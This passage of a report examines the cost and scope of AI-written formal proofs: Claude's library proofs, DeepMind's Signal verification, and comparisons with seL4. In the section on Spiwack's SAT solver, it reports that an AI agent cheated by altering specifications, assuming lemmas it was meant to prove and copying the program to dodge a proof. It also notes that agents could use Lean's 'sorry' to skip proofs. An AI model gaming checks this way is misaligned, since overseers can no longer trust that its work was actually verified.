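Claude also proved two results that are much stronger than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that the first was a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. This is stronger than proving that decompressing compressed data returns the original, because a library that returned its input unchanged would meet that requirement without producing the zlib format. Claude had a precise public definition to start from, as Project Everest did for its ciphers.

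The second is an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust by Claude and verified with Verus. The proof is meant to show that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. But CPython is a large C program, so the proof has to rely on a mathematical description of its behaviour, which could be wrong. To compare the two interpreters directly, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs through both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases.

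The two interpreters disagreed on the remaining 850 or so programs. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases. They don't invalidate the proof, but they show that "proved equivalent to CPython" would be too strong a summary. The tests provide evidence about the specification that no proof could, but this evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests because random programs look little like the ones people write. The rate of agreement on real code could be higher or lower.

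### What outsiders can check

According to EconoTimes, the published proofs cover targets that needed no code changes, and Anthropic is also releasing previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. EconoTimes doesn't mention any published proofs for patched libraries, where an outsider would most want to see what Claude changed.

A mistake in the machine model could affect all 239 theorems at once, and rerunning the proof checker would not reveal it. For example, when a program asks Linux to read 1,000 bytes from a file or a network connection, Linux may return only 600, and the program has to ask again for the rest. If a model always returned the full 1,000, Claude could prove a program safe even though it mishandles shorter reads. Someone who knows Linux well has to check the model for such mistakes.

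The figure of 239 is also a count of successes, so it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Succeeding on 239 of 300 entry points would suggest that Claude can verify most code of this type, while 239 of 3,000 might mean that it verified only the easy ones. The published specifications of failed targets can help show how many it tried, as long as Anthropic has released all of them.

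The choice of targets matters as much as the success rate. OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects, but the machine model rules out many of them because it allows only one thread and no code loaded during the run. Libraries that read a file and return a result, such as parsers and decompressors, fit these limits well, while browsers and most servers do not.

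## Computing, time and human work behind the 123-library proofs

Claude reportedly used more than 100 million tokens on each proof, and often several hundred million. The project took a few weeks, and checking one finished proof takes between 30 minutes and several hours of processor time. OpenNET's report on the project omits the total cost, the number of failed attempts and the staff hours, so the cost has to be calculated from the number of tokens used.

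### The price of 300 million tokens

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, a month before the announcement of the proofs. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) gives its list prices per million tokens as $4 for input (text the model reads), $20 for output (text it writes), $5 for a cache write and $0.20 for a cache read.

The last two prices matter because a model writes a long proof in many small steps. It adds a few lines, runs the proof checker, reads the result and tries again, and each step requires the whole conversation so far. To avoid processing all that text from scratch every time, the company's computers can store their intermediate results (a cache write) and reuse them at the next step (a cache read). A cache read costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

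The bill is the number of tokens of each kind times its price, added up:

cost = N_input × p_input + N_write × p_write + N_read × p_read + N_output × p_output

Here each N is a number of tokens in millions and each p is a price per million. Suppose that a proof takes 300 million tokens, of which 90% are cache reads, 5% cache writes and 5% output. The cost is then

270 × $0.20 + 15 × $5 + 15 × $20 = $54 + $75 + $300 = $429.

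If all 300 million were output, the cost would be $6,000. For 239 entry points, the two assumptions give about $0.1 million and $1.4 million.

These sums are an illustration, not Anthropic's actual expenses, because both the 300 million tokens and the percentages are assumptions. A proof that took 100 million tokens would cost a third as much. The percentages matter more than the total, because in the cheaper case output makes up only 5% of the tokens but 70% of the bill.

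### How much of the total was output?

In long sessions, well over 90% of the tokens are cache reads. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by Claude and half returned by the proof checker, the conversation is 400,000 tokens long after 200 steps, which fits within Opus 5.5's limit of one million. Claude has written only 200,000 tokens, but it has read through a conversation averaging about 200,000 tokens 200 times, which makes 40 million tokens of cache reads. The session costs about $14, of which $8 is for cache reads, $2 for cache writes and $4 for output. At that rate, 300 million tokens would cost about $100.

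There is some evidence that output made up more than 5% of the tokens. If Claude used 300 million tokens on each of 239 proofs, it used about 72 billion in total, and 5% of that is 3.6 billion. For the billion lines of Rocq that Keles mentions, that is 3.6 tokens per line, or perhaps 15 characters, even if none of the output was reasoning. The share could still be as low as 5% if Claude produced many of the lines without typing them, for example by copying files or running a script. Copying is quite plausible, given how much code the programs share.

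At ten tokens per line (a guess), a billion lines typed by Claude would take 10 billion output tokens. At Opus 5.5's price, that would cost $200,000, not counting the tokens used for reasoning or reading.

It's also possible that the reported 72 billion tokens include only output. In its account of the Fermat proof, Anthropic counts only output tokens, about six billion, or about 460 for each line of the finished proof. If all 72 billion tokens for the library proofs were output, they would come to about 400 for each of the roughly 180 million finished lines, which is close to the Fermat figure. This comparison excludes the billion lines of Rocq because they presumably include discarded drafts. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since the two projects used different proof assistants on very different material.

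If the count leaves out reading, $6,000 per proof is too low. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* that running Opus 5.5 through ten benchmarks cost $8,708 and produced 260 million tokens of output. The output alone would have cost $5,200, so everything else added about two thirds to that. If the same proportion applied to a proof with 300 million tokens of output, the proof would cost about $10,000.

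| Assumption about each proof, at Opus 5.5 list prices | One proof | 239 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens, nearly all cache reads (the 200-step session) | about $100 | about $25,000 |
| 300 million tokens: 90% cache reads, 5% cache writes, 5% output | $429 | about $0.1 million |
| 300 million tokens, all output | $6,000 | $1.4 million |
| 300 million tokens of output, plus reading in the same proportion as in the benchmark run | about $10,000 | $2.4 million |

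The first row is hard to reconcile with a billion lines of Rocq unless Claude copied nearly all of them. A cost of $0.2 million to $2.4 million for the whole set seems more likely. A breakdown of the tokens by kind would narrow this wide range the most.

### Which Claude?

OpenNET doesn't give the version of Claude. The run may have started before Opus 5.5 was available, since a few weeks of proving, plus time to write up the results, barely fit between 22 September and 22 October. At the prices of the previous model, Opus 5 ($5 for input, $25 for output, $6.25 for cache writes and $0.50 for cache reads), the $429 proof would have cost $604.

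A stronger model would have cost more. Franzen writes that Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's flagship for the general public, costs 150% more than Opus 5.5, which means $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a proof that took 300 million output tokens would have cost $15,000, and 239 such proofs would have cost about $3.6 million.

The older and more expensive models matter less to anyone thinking of repeating the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If that is also true of Rocq proofs about machine code, they can use the cheaper Opus 5.5 whichever model Anthropic used. They may also need fewer tokens, because newer models tend to finish a task with less text and a later project could reuse some of the proofs.

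### Paying for failures

The reported token count probably includes rejected attempts at proofs that Claude eventually finished, since those tokens are hard to separate from the ones that led to success. A count of tokens per proof would normally leave out tokens used on entry points that Claude never managed to prove.

If c is the average cost of an attempt on one entry point, whether or not it succeeds, and A is the number of entry points attempted, then the cost per finished proof is

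c × A / 239.

Counting failed attempts, a $429 proof really costs $539 if there were 300 attempts, and about $5,400 if there were 3,000. Even these figures may be too low, because a failed attempt continues until somebody stops it and can easily cost more than a successful one.

AI companies often leave out the number of failed attempts when they announce results. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI solved ten old mathematical problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each, it didn't say how many other problems had used up $2,000 without a solution. This omission matters more for a collection of libraries than for a famous theorem. Someone who wants one particular proof can be pleased with one success, but a maintainer wants to know the chance that money spent on their library will produce anything.

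Failed proof attempts can still produce useful work. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem went wrong because the agents (copies of the model working in parallel) lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating well. According to Anthropic, about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, still came from those attempts. A failed library proof could similarly produce usable results about shared routines, or a bug report.

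### Why Anthropic didn't pay list price

The list price that customers pay has to cover the chips and electricity that produce the tokens, and also contribute to training new models, salaries and profit. When Anthropic runs Claude for its own research, the extra expense is mainly chips and electricity, so it's probably below list price. How far below depends on whether the chips would otherwise have been idle. If customers are waiting for capacity, the real cost of the research is the revenue Anthropic loses by using the tokens for proofs instead of selling them.

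Some companies build this difference into their prices. In Franzen's price table, the Chinese company DeepSeek charges $3.96 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro model at peak hours and $1.98 off-peak. Proof writing can run off-peak because nobody needs the output immediately.

Anthropic used an internal research model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1, for the Fermat proof. Because unreleased models have no list price, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* presents its $300,000 figure for the run as an illustration, based on six billion output tokens at $50 per million. OpenAI used an internal version of its next major model, Astra, for its mathematical problems, but calculated the cost at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

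Customers don't always pay list price either. Anthropic describes a small experiment in which agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to prove Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so such a proof can cost much less than its tokens would at list price. Anthropic also offers researchers free or discounted subscriptions and credits. The maintainers of an open-source library might get similar help, but somebody else would then bear the cost. List price is the better guide to whether ordinary software owners could afford these proofs, since subsidies for a few projects may not extend to all of them.

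### Processor time for checking

Checking the proofs costs almost nothing compared with writing them. Checking all 239 would take about 120 hours of processor time at 30 minutes each, or about 1,200 hours at five hours each. Even at a dollar an hour, well above the usual price of renting one processor core, the total would be between $120 and $1,200. An outsider can check a single proof for a few dollars without using an AI model.

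The checker also has to run while the proof is being written. If Claude had rechecked a whole proof after each of 200 changes, at two hours per check, the checks would have taken nearly 17 days. It presumably checked small pieces and put them together later.

The Fermat project's agents used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps each theorem's statement and proof in separate files. Later theorems rely only on the statements of earlier ones, so if an agent rewrites a proof without changing the statement, the computer has to recheck only the rewritten part. An agent can also use a theorem that another agent is still trying to prove.

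Several hours is far longer than the engineering teams Dodds describes would allow for a check that runs on every code change. If a computer can check parts of the proof separately, splitting the work between processors can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total processor time.

### Why a few weeks were enough

The calendar time depends mostly on how many copies of Claude run at once. The 239 proofs are about separate programs, so agents can work on all of them at the same time, and twice as many agents could finish in roughly half the time with about the same number of tokens. This speedup is limited because some steps in a proof have to wait for others.

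In the Fermat run, dozens of agents wrote six billion tokens in 11 days, or about 6,300 a second. If the library run took three weeks, Anthropic could have managed the required rate whether all 72 billion tokens were output or only 5% were. The first case would have needed about 40,000 tokens a second, more than six times the Fermat rate and therefore probably hundreds of agents. The second would have needed about 2,000 a second, less than a third of the Fermat rate.

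A short run helps if a library has to be verified before a release, but it doesn't make the proof cheaper. A small company could hit its provider's usage limits long before it had hundreds of agents running, and would then have to wait longer for the proof.

### How many people, for how long?

Anthropic's announcement, from its Frontier Red Team, lists 15 authors. If all 15 worked full-time for four weeks, the project took 60 person-weeks, or about 1.3 person-years at 46 working weeks a year. If each worked one day a week for three weeks, it took 9 person-weeks, or 0.2 person-years. Across 239 entry points, that is between an hour and a half and a little over a working day of human work per proof.

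The author list is only a rough guide to the human work involved. Some authors may have contributed a few days of advice, and people who kept the computers running or reviewed patches may not be listed. The list includes the two founders of Theorem, so at least some of the work came from verification specialists, whom most software projects don't have.

Even 1.3 person-years of labour could be a large part of the total cost. At the rates implied by the seL4 papers, that labour would cost about $180,000 to $320,000, more than the tokens cost in the $429 case. Specialists at an AI company today probably cost considerably more.

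The estimate also leaves out the time spent on preparation. Before Claude could prove anything about a RISC-V program running on Linux, Theorem had to work on the mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. Somebody also had to build the software that turns a fuzz test into a theorem, passes it to Claude and collects the results. OpenNET describes the translation of the tests as automatic, which saves labour on each library once people are satisfied that the translator works.

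The Fermat project also relied on uncounted human work. The only human help with the mathematics was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a suggestion to give one theorem priority. But the run succeeded only after the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. The 11 days don't include the time it took to develop that platform.

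If the machine model and the tools for the library proofs took five person-years, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about a week of work for each of 239 entry points, or about an hour for each of 10,000. A week is several times more than the highest estimate for the run itself.

The time people need to review the results doesn't fall in the same way. If a person spends half an hour checking that each theorem states the property the fuzz test was meant to check, 239 theorems take about three weeks of full-time work. Reviewing 300 of Claude's patches at two hours each would take another 600 hours, or 15 person-weeks. Much of that work would fall on the libraries' maintainers, who aren't listed as authors and whose time isn't included in the token bill.

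## Other large verification projects done with AI

Between August and November 2026, at least four teams besides Anthropic's published machine-checked proofs about real software, produced with heavy use of AI. They used different models, proof tools and processors, so the ability isn't limited to Claude or Rocq. The fall in cost is harder to confirm, because the team behind the largest of these proofs hasn't published its computing costs.

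### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code and its first public result, a set of proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Earlier proofs about messaging protocols mostly covered only the design, but programmers can turn a sound design into faulty code. Like Anthropic and Theorem, DeepMind therefore worked on compiled instructions, in its case for 64-bit ARM, the type of processor in nearly all phones.

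*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and agents divided the work. People guided one agent as it turned Signal's security goals into exact statements in Lean. Human experts reviewed every statement, according to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). Other agents, running on Google's Gemini Carbon model, then wrote the proofs on their own. Finally, agents reviewed the result and marked about 1% of it for a person to look at again.

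DeepMind treats the agents that write proofs as untrusted, for good reason. Lean allows a user to put off a proof by writing the word `sorry`:

```
theorem messages_stay_secret : Secret messages := by
  sorry
```

Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. It prints a warning but accepts the theorem, and later proofs can build on it. This helps a person working on a draft, but an agent could use it to skip a hard proof. DeepMind bans `sorry` and a command that passes part of a proof to compiled code outside the proof checker, according to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026). DeepMind's system also replays every proof in a fresh environment.

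The finished proofs have about 6.5 million lines. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives over six million in its main text, which agrees with the technical paper. The short summary attached to the announcement, which search engines and link previews can display, gives "over three million lines", probably left over from an earlier draft.

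All these lines depend on about 26,000 trusted ones, or one for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted lines contain the security specifications and the model of the processor. AI models helped draft the specifications, so it's safer to say that people approved the 26,000 lines than that people wrote them, as AI Founders says in its headline.

The 1% marked for review may still have been a lot of work. It came to 65,000 of the 6.5 million lines. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour would need 325 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work.

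### What happens when someone steals a key

Signal's encryption has two main parts, and the proofs cover both. In the handshake, called PQXDH, two phones agree on a first secret key. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the key as messages go back and forth. A much simplified ratchet computes each key from the one before:

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on,

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each phone deletes the old key after use. A thief who steals k₁₀ can't work back to k₉, so earlier messages remain secret. This property is forward secrecy.

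The thief can still compute k₁₁ and every later key, though. To prevent this, the phones regularly mix in a fresh random secret s that they have just agreed on:

k₁₁ = H(k₁₀, s).

Anyone who has k₁₀ but not s is now locked out again, a property called post-compromise security. The proofs establish both properties for Signal's actual ratchet, which is more complicated. They also establish the secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means that a message comes from the person it appears to come from. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) counts ten theorems in all.

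Each theorem is proved on the assumption that the underlying cryptography is strong. If someone found a fast way to reverse H, the theorems would still be valid, but Signal's messages would no longer be safe. Every proof about a protocol needs an assumption like this, and cryptographers trust it because attacks have failed over a long period.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs about messages cover attackers with ordinary computers. Against a future quantum computer, the team proved only that the handshake stays secret, and only in a symbolic model. Such a model assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key and limits the attacker to a fixed list of moves. A real attacker might find a move that isn't on the list. PQXDH also still relies on older mathematics to establish who is at the other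 end, so the proofs don't rule out impersonation by someone with a quantum computer.

### How much of Signal the proofs cover

The compiled program in the theorems is a small command-line tool that calls version 0.105.4 of libsignal, sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. Like Claude's theorems about fuzz tests, the guarantee therefore applies to a library only as one particular program uses it.

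The proofs don't cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, the use of one account on several devices, or leaks through timing or power consumption. They also don't cover key generation, which is a serious gap. If a phone's random numbers were predictable, an attacker could compute its keys, and all ten theorems would still be true. AI Founders also lists five other modules of libsignal as outside the proofs, including the ones for usernames and media.

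AI Founders also lists memory safety as future work, although it's the main thing that Claude proved about the 123 libraries. Signal's code is in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. Neither project's theorems should be ranked above the other's, because a memory-safe program can still leak every secret it handles, and a proof of secrecy that assumes memory safety doesn't show that the program is memory-safe.

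As a test, the DeepMind team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the code. The agents proved that each faulty version violated one of the security theorems. That is much better evidence than a failed proof attempt, which may only mean that the agents weren't good enough. But the team already knew about both bugs, so the test gives little evidence of how reliably the system would find unknown ones. The system found no new flaws in the current code, whereas Claude's work on the fuzzed libraries found hundreds of errors. However, experts had already studied Signal's protocol closely, including with formal methods.

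### Five people for four weeks

The project took four weeks. According to AI Founders, the technology news site The Register reported that five people worked on it. That is at most 20 person-weeks, or a little over 0.4 person-years. The paper has nine authors. If all nine had worked full-time, the total would be 36 person-weeks, still less than one person-year.

However, the team built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI, so it didn't have to work out from scratch what a secure ratchet should guarantee. Building AlphaProof Code also took work. It would be useful to know how long the same team would need for a protocol that nobody had analysed before.

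Google declined to tell Wired what the computing cost, saying only that the approach is computationally demanding. The paper's abstract suggests that AI can make verification practical where it was "historically too expensive for most software". The low human effort supports part of that claim, but the rest depends on the undisclosed computing cost. Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, was more cautious, telling Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

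### An x86 program with the usual C library

Zellic and V12 worked with x86, which neither Claude nor DeepMind's agents dealt with. They also used glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, while Claude's programs had used a smaller one called musl. These differences make the job harder. According to Leip, a plain C program typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own first line with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V. One of the routines it calls during this startup compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, while the glibc version that ran on the team's processor has 316, with 45 jumps, because it is heavily optimised.

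Every glibc program starts up in a similar way, so later proofs can reuse much of this work. But glibc has several versions of some routines and chooses among them based on the exact processor, and the published theorem assumes the processor in the team's development machine. Covering other common processors would require proving more versions.

The theorem covers the program from when Linux starts it to when it exits, including reserving memory, reading input and writing output. It guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can do before the crash, including what it can print. The team also assumed that Linux never refuses a request for memory, so a program that mishandles a refusal, a common fault in C, could still satisfy a theorem of this kind.

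The project took about six weeks, from mid-September to the publication of its first proofs on 30 October, including work on the x86 model in Lean. Leip describes the method as frontier models combined with "expert human guidance", which could mean 12 person-weeks of work if two specialists worked full-time, or 60 if ten did. The result addresses a reasonable doubt about Claude's work by showing that models and experts together can handle x86. But it is a research preview with a few theorems, and it gives no basis for estimating the cost of proving hundreds.

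### Fewer lines for a stronger property

Two other teams kept their proofs much shorter by working on source code instead of compiled code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of Rust in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, using agents that wrote the proofs autonomously. The whole Lean development has 237,000 lines, or about 14 for each line of Rust. Claude's proofs about the fuzzed libraries have very roughly 165 lines for each line of C, but most of them cover only the absence of crashes, while the SymCrypt proofs establish functional correctness.

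Much of the saving comes from a tool called Aeneas and from Rust's rules about memory. Suppose a function changes one cell of an array `a`, and the program also uses an array `b`. In C, `a` and `b` may be two names for overlapping memory, so a proof has to show that changing `a` doesn't change `b`. Rust's compiler doesn't allow one part of a program to change data while another part is using it. Aeneas can therefore translate the function into a mathematical function that takes the old array and returns a new one. A proof about the translated function doesn't have to deal with overlapping arrays, registers or memory addresses.

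Anyone who relies on these proofs has to trust the Rust compiler and Aeneas's translation, whereas a proof about machine code doesn't require trusting either. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for many projects, but the approach can't be used on the C code that makes up much of the world's older software unless somebody rewrites it in Rust first.

A system called CryptoProver requires even less human work. People supply contracts, which state what a cryptographic library's public functions must do, and a fixed set of trusted mathematical facts. An agent then writes all the specifications and proofs in between, and Verus checks them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that the system verified production libraries in hours without changing the code that runs. For one of them, a widely used implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, the agent proved that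 the code matches the cipher's public standard.

The hours are counted only from the point when the contracts and trusted facts exist. The ChaCha20 proof also covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions, which use special instructions to process several pieces of data at once. Most PCs would normally run one of these. Galois found that most of the cost lay in optimised code like this, so the time for the portable version may be a poor guide to the time for the rest.

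### What the Fermat proof suggests about tokens

Of the large AI-written proofs, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has the clearest token count. Claude used six billion output tokens to write 13 million lines, or roughly 460 tokens per line, a ratio that helped to estimate the cost of the library proofs. Anthropic also reports that Claude proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. That is about 200,000 output tokens per theorem proved, or about $10 at Fable 5.1's list price.

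At 460 tokens per line, the Signal proofs would have taken 3 billion output tokens. These would cost $60,000 to $150,000 at $20 to $50 per million, plus the cost of input tokens, though Google's price for Gemini Carbon may be quite different from Anthropic's prices. The figure of 460 tokens per line may also not apply to the Signal proofs. If output made up only 5% of the tokens in Claude's library run, that run needed about 20 output tokens per finished line. At that rate, the Signal proofs would have taken 130 million output tokens, which would cost as little as $2,600.

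There are reasons to expect software proofs to need fewer tokens per line than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Proofs about compiled code are repetitive, so an agent can copy much of the text. The Fermat proof draws on several fields of mathematics, and Claude had to define many of the concepts before proving anything about them.

Other differences make software harder to verify. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and Claude had a simplified version of Wiles's argument to follow. A program usually comes with no written argument for its correctness, and it may be wrong. An agent that fails to prove a statement about a program has to decide whether to try harder or look for a bug, and it can waste a lot of tokens if it chooses wrongly.

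Claude could also build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. No equally broad library exists for software, so Zellic and V12 had to start with glibc's start-up code.

Then there is the question of what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n with n > 2.

A program could confirm that Claude's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. Signal's theorems needed specifications and a processor model 26,000 lines long, and no standard version existed to compare them with. Signal's software can also change, so its proofs may need updating.

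The Fermat run is better evidence about calendar time than about the price of verifying software. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to write the same proof in Lean since 2024 and expected it to take years, but Claude took 11 days. After reviewing the result, Buzzard said such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". His judgement carries some weight because he knows the material and doesn't work for Anthropic.

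### Why successes can't give a price

The teams that did the work wrote nearly all these reports. Outsiders can recheck the published proofs, but they can't count the failed attempts, and a company that spends heavily on a proof without finishing it has little reason to announce the failure.

The choice of programs also limits how far these results apply to ordinary software. Signal, SymCrypt and ChaCha20 are all cryptography, which is unusually well suited to verification because it has precise public definitions and people have been writing proofs about it for decades. Photo editors and payroll systems have neither advantage, so verifying one payroll system would be better evidence about ordinary software than verifying these three.

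The people on these projects were also unusually well qualified. DeepMind's authors include Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote a standard textbook on cryptography, and several of the SymCrypt authors had worked on Project Everest. The 20 person-weeks for Signal were therefore 20 weeks of work by leading experts. Five ordinary engineers with the same agents might take much longer, or might approve a specification with a mistake in it. To find out how much of the saving comes from AI, somebody would have to give the same program to similar teams, some with AI and some without.

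### One programmer and a small solver

People who try verification on a small budget are more willing to describe what went wrong, which makes their reports useful. Arnaud Spiwack, of the software consultancy Tweag, has a doctorate in formal proofs and wanted to know whether he could write only specifications and leave the code and proofs to an AI agent. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes how he used this method to build a small SAT solver in Rocq. A SAT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. For example, "(a or b) and not a" is true only when a is false and b is true.

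The short specification requires that any values the solver returns make the formula true, and that no such values exist if it reports none. But the main invariant behind the proof took about 50 lines, and Spiwack at first left parts of it out. Each mistake took a long time to discover because the agent was slow to prove a statement or give up on it. The solver's command-line interface and the part that reads the formula had no useful specification.

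The experiment produced a working solver with proofs considerably faster than Spiwack could have written both by hand, but not faster than he could have written the solver alone. The second comparison is the relevant one for a project that would never otherwise have included proofs.

Proofs also used most of the tokens. Spiwack guesses that they cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code. His weekly allowance almost always ran out in under two days, and once by mid-afternoon on the first day. Someone working like this five days a week would need at least two and a half allowances. A cheaper model gave "disastrous" results.

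The agent also cheated by changing specifications, assuming lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once copying the whole program to avoid proving a revised version correct. Rocq can't detect that a specification has been altered, so Spiwack had to look for such changes himself among thousands of lines. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where changes are easier to notice. DeepMind's rule that agents can't alter an approved specification addresses the same problem, but a lone programmer has to set up that protection first.

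By the end, the proof file was more than 7,000 lines long and Spiwack no longer understood it. When the agent was slow, he couldn't tell whether it was lost or the proof was poorly structured, so he had no way to make the proof cheaper.

He is more favourable about agents' work on existing proofs. When a small change to the program broke proofs in several files, the agent was good at finding and repairing them, a job that had taken the seL4 team months for some changes. He also mentions that another programmer used an agent to help move a verified garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that frees unused memory, to a new version of F*. This still took a lot of human work, but considerably less than moving it by hand.

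Spiwack's trial covered only one small program, and he is open about selling his expertise. But it has the advantage of including his own time and frustration, which a count of finished proof lines leaves out.

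## Comparing the old and new costs on equal terms

The proof of seL4 took 20.5 person-years, and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal took about 0.4. The two teams proved different things about different programs, so the 47-fold difference isn't a reliable measure of how much less labor verification now takes.

| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (early version) | 123 libraries | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
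| Property proved | The kernel does only what its specification allows | Compiled programs behave as the C source prescribes | 239 small programs end without a crash | Secrecy, authentication and recovery after key theft in Signal |
| Level of code | C | Rocq source | RISC-V machine code | ARM machine code |
| Code size | 8,700 lines | 5,900 lines | About 18,000 instructions per program | Unknown |
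| Proof size | 200,000 lines | 36,000 lines, with specifications | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| Human effort | 20.5 person-years | 3 person-years | Unknown; perhaps 0.2 to 1.3 person-years | About 0.4 person-years |
| Computing cost | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps $0.2 million to $2.4 million | Unknown |
| Trusted base | Isabelle, compiler, start-up code, hardware model | Rocq, definitions of C and of the processor's instructions | Rocq, model of RISC-V and Linux, theorem statements | Lean, 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, strength of the cryptography |

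The missing computing costs matter only for the two AI projects. When people wrote the proofs, computing was a minor expense compared with salaries, but it could now be the largest expense.

### Lines of proof per line of code

seL4 has 23 lines of proof for each line of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's prediction, uses this ratio as its first piece of evidence that verification was expensive. CompCert comes out much lower, at between five and six in the early version, though Dafny gives eight.

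For the libraries, the ratio of proof to code depends on which code you count. A typical program has 33 lines of proof per instruction, or about 165 per line of C if a line compiles to five instructions. Suppose a program is built around a small library such as cJSON, and only a tenth of the program's code belongs to the library. Dividing the whole proof by the library's own lines gives about 1,650. Leaving out the proofs about shared code brings the ratio back to about 165. The higher figure applies if you need one proof from scratch, and the lower one if you can reuse proofs about the shared code.

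Both figures depend on the guess of five instructions per line, which may be much too high. xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and compiles to 8,725 RISC-V instructions, or 1.3 per line. At that rate, Claude's library would have about 44 lines of proof per line of C, less than twice seL4's ratio.

Even a ratio of 1,650 wouldn't show that the proofs are expensive. When people wrote proofs, length was a good guide to effort, but a model can produce a long, repetitive proof cheaply. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what its proof contains, with two exceptions. People may have to adapt the proof when the code changes, and a complicated proof can use enormous amounts of memory in the checker. A high ratio is a warning sign for those two problems.

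Lines per person-year are even more misleading. DeepMind's team produced about 15 million and the seL4 team about 10,000, but that doesn't mean a member of DeepMind's team did about 1,500 times as much useful work.

### Twenty person-weeks against twenty person-years

The figure of 47 depends heavily on its inputs, even if the two jobs were equally hard. Counting all nine authors on DeepMind's paper instead of five people raises the effort to nearly 0.8 person-years and lowers the ratio to 26. Also replacing the 20.5 person-years for seL4 with Klein's estimate of 6 for a second kernel lowers the ratio to below eight.

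A better test would give the same job to the same person with and without AI. The closest example is in slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that rejects programs which might use the same data in conflicting ways. With Claude's help, Sergey finished the 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, which would make the work with Claude about four to five times faster.

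Nobody did the job without AI, so the cost of doing it that way is a guess. The work used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are several versions old. These models repaired broken proofs and carried a pattern from one case to the next, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. Later models may need less help with that.

A saving of four or five times, though much smaller than 47, would bring the cost of a verified kernel close to that of an ordinary one. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering, and they considered reducing the effort by a factor of five "not an unachievable goal".

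### One kernel against another

xv6 offers the closest match to seL4, because it is also a kernel and about three quarters the size. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it in 102 days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That includes building a new framework for proofs about hardware. If both worked full-time without other help, the project took about 0.6 person-years if the 102 days include weekends, or 0.9 if they were all working days.

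Their main theorem limits what can appear on the computer's console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as a message that `echo` failed to start. To prove this, they had to specify and verify every function in the kernel. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once and a power cut at any moment, after which the files on the disk must still be in order.

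The xv6 proof is harder in several respects than the seL4 team's 2009 proof. The seL4 proof was about C code, and its hardware model had no caches. It left out the start-up code and the TLB, a small table where the processor stores the location of each program's memory. The xv6 proof covers both, as well as a file system, which seL4 leaves to other programs.

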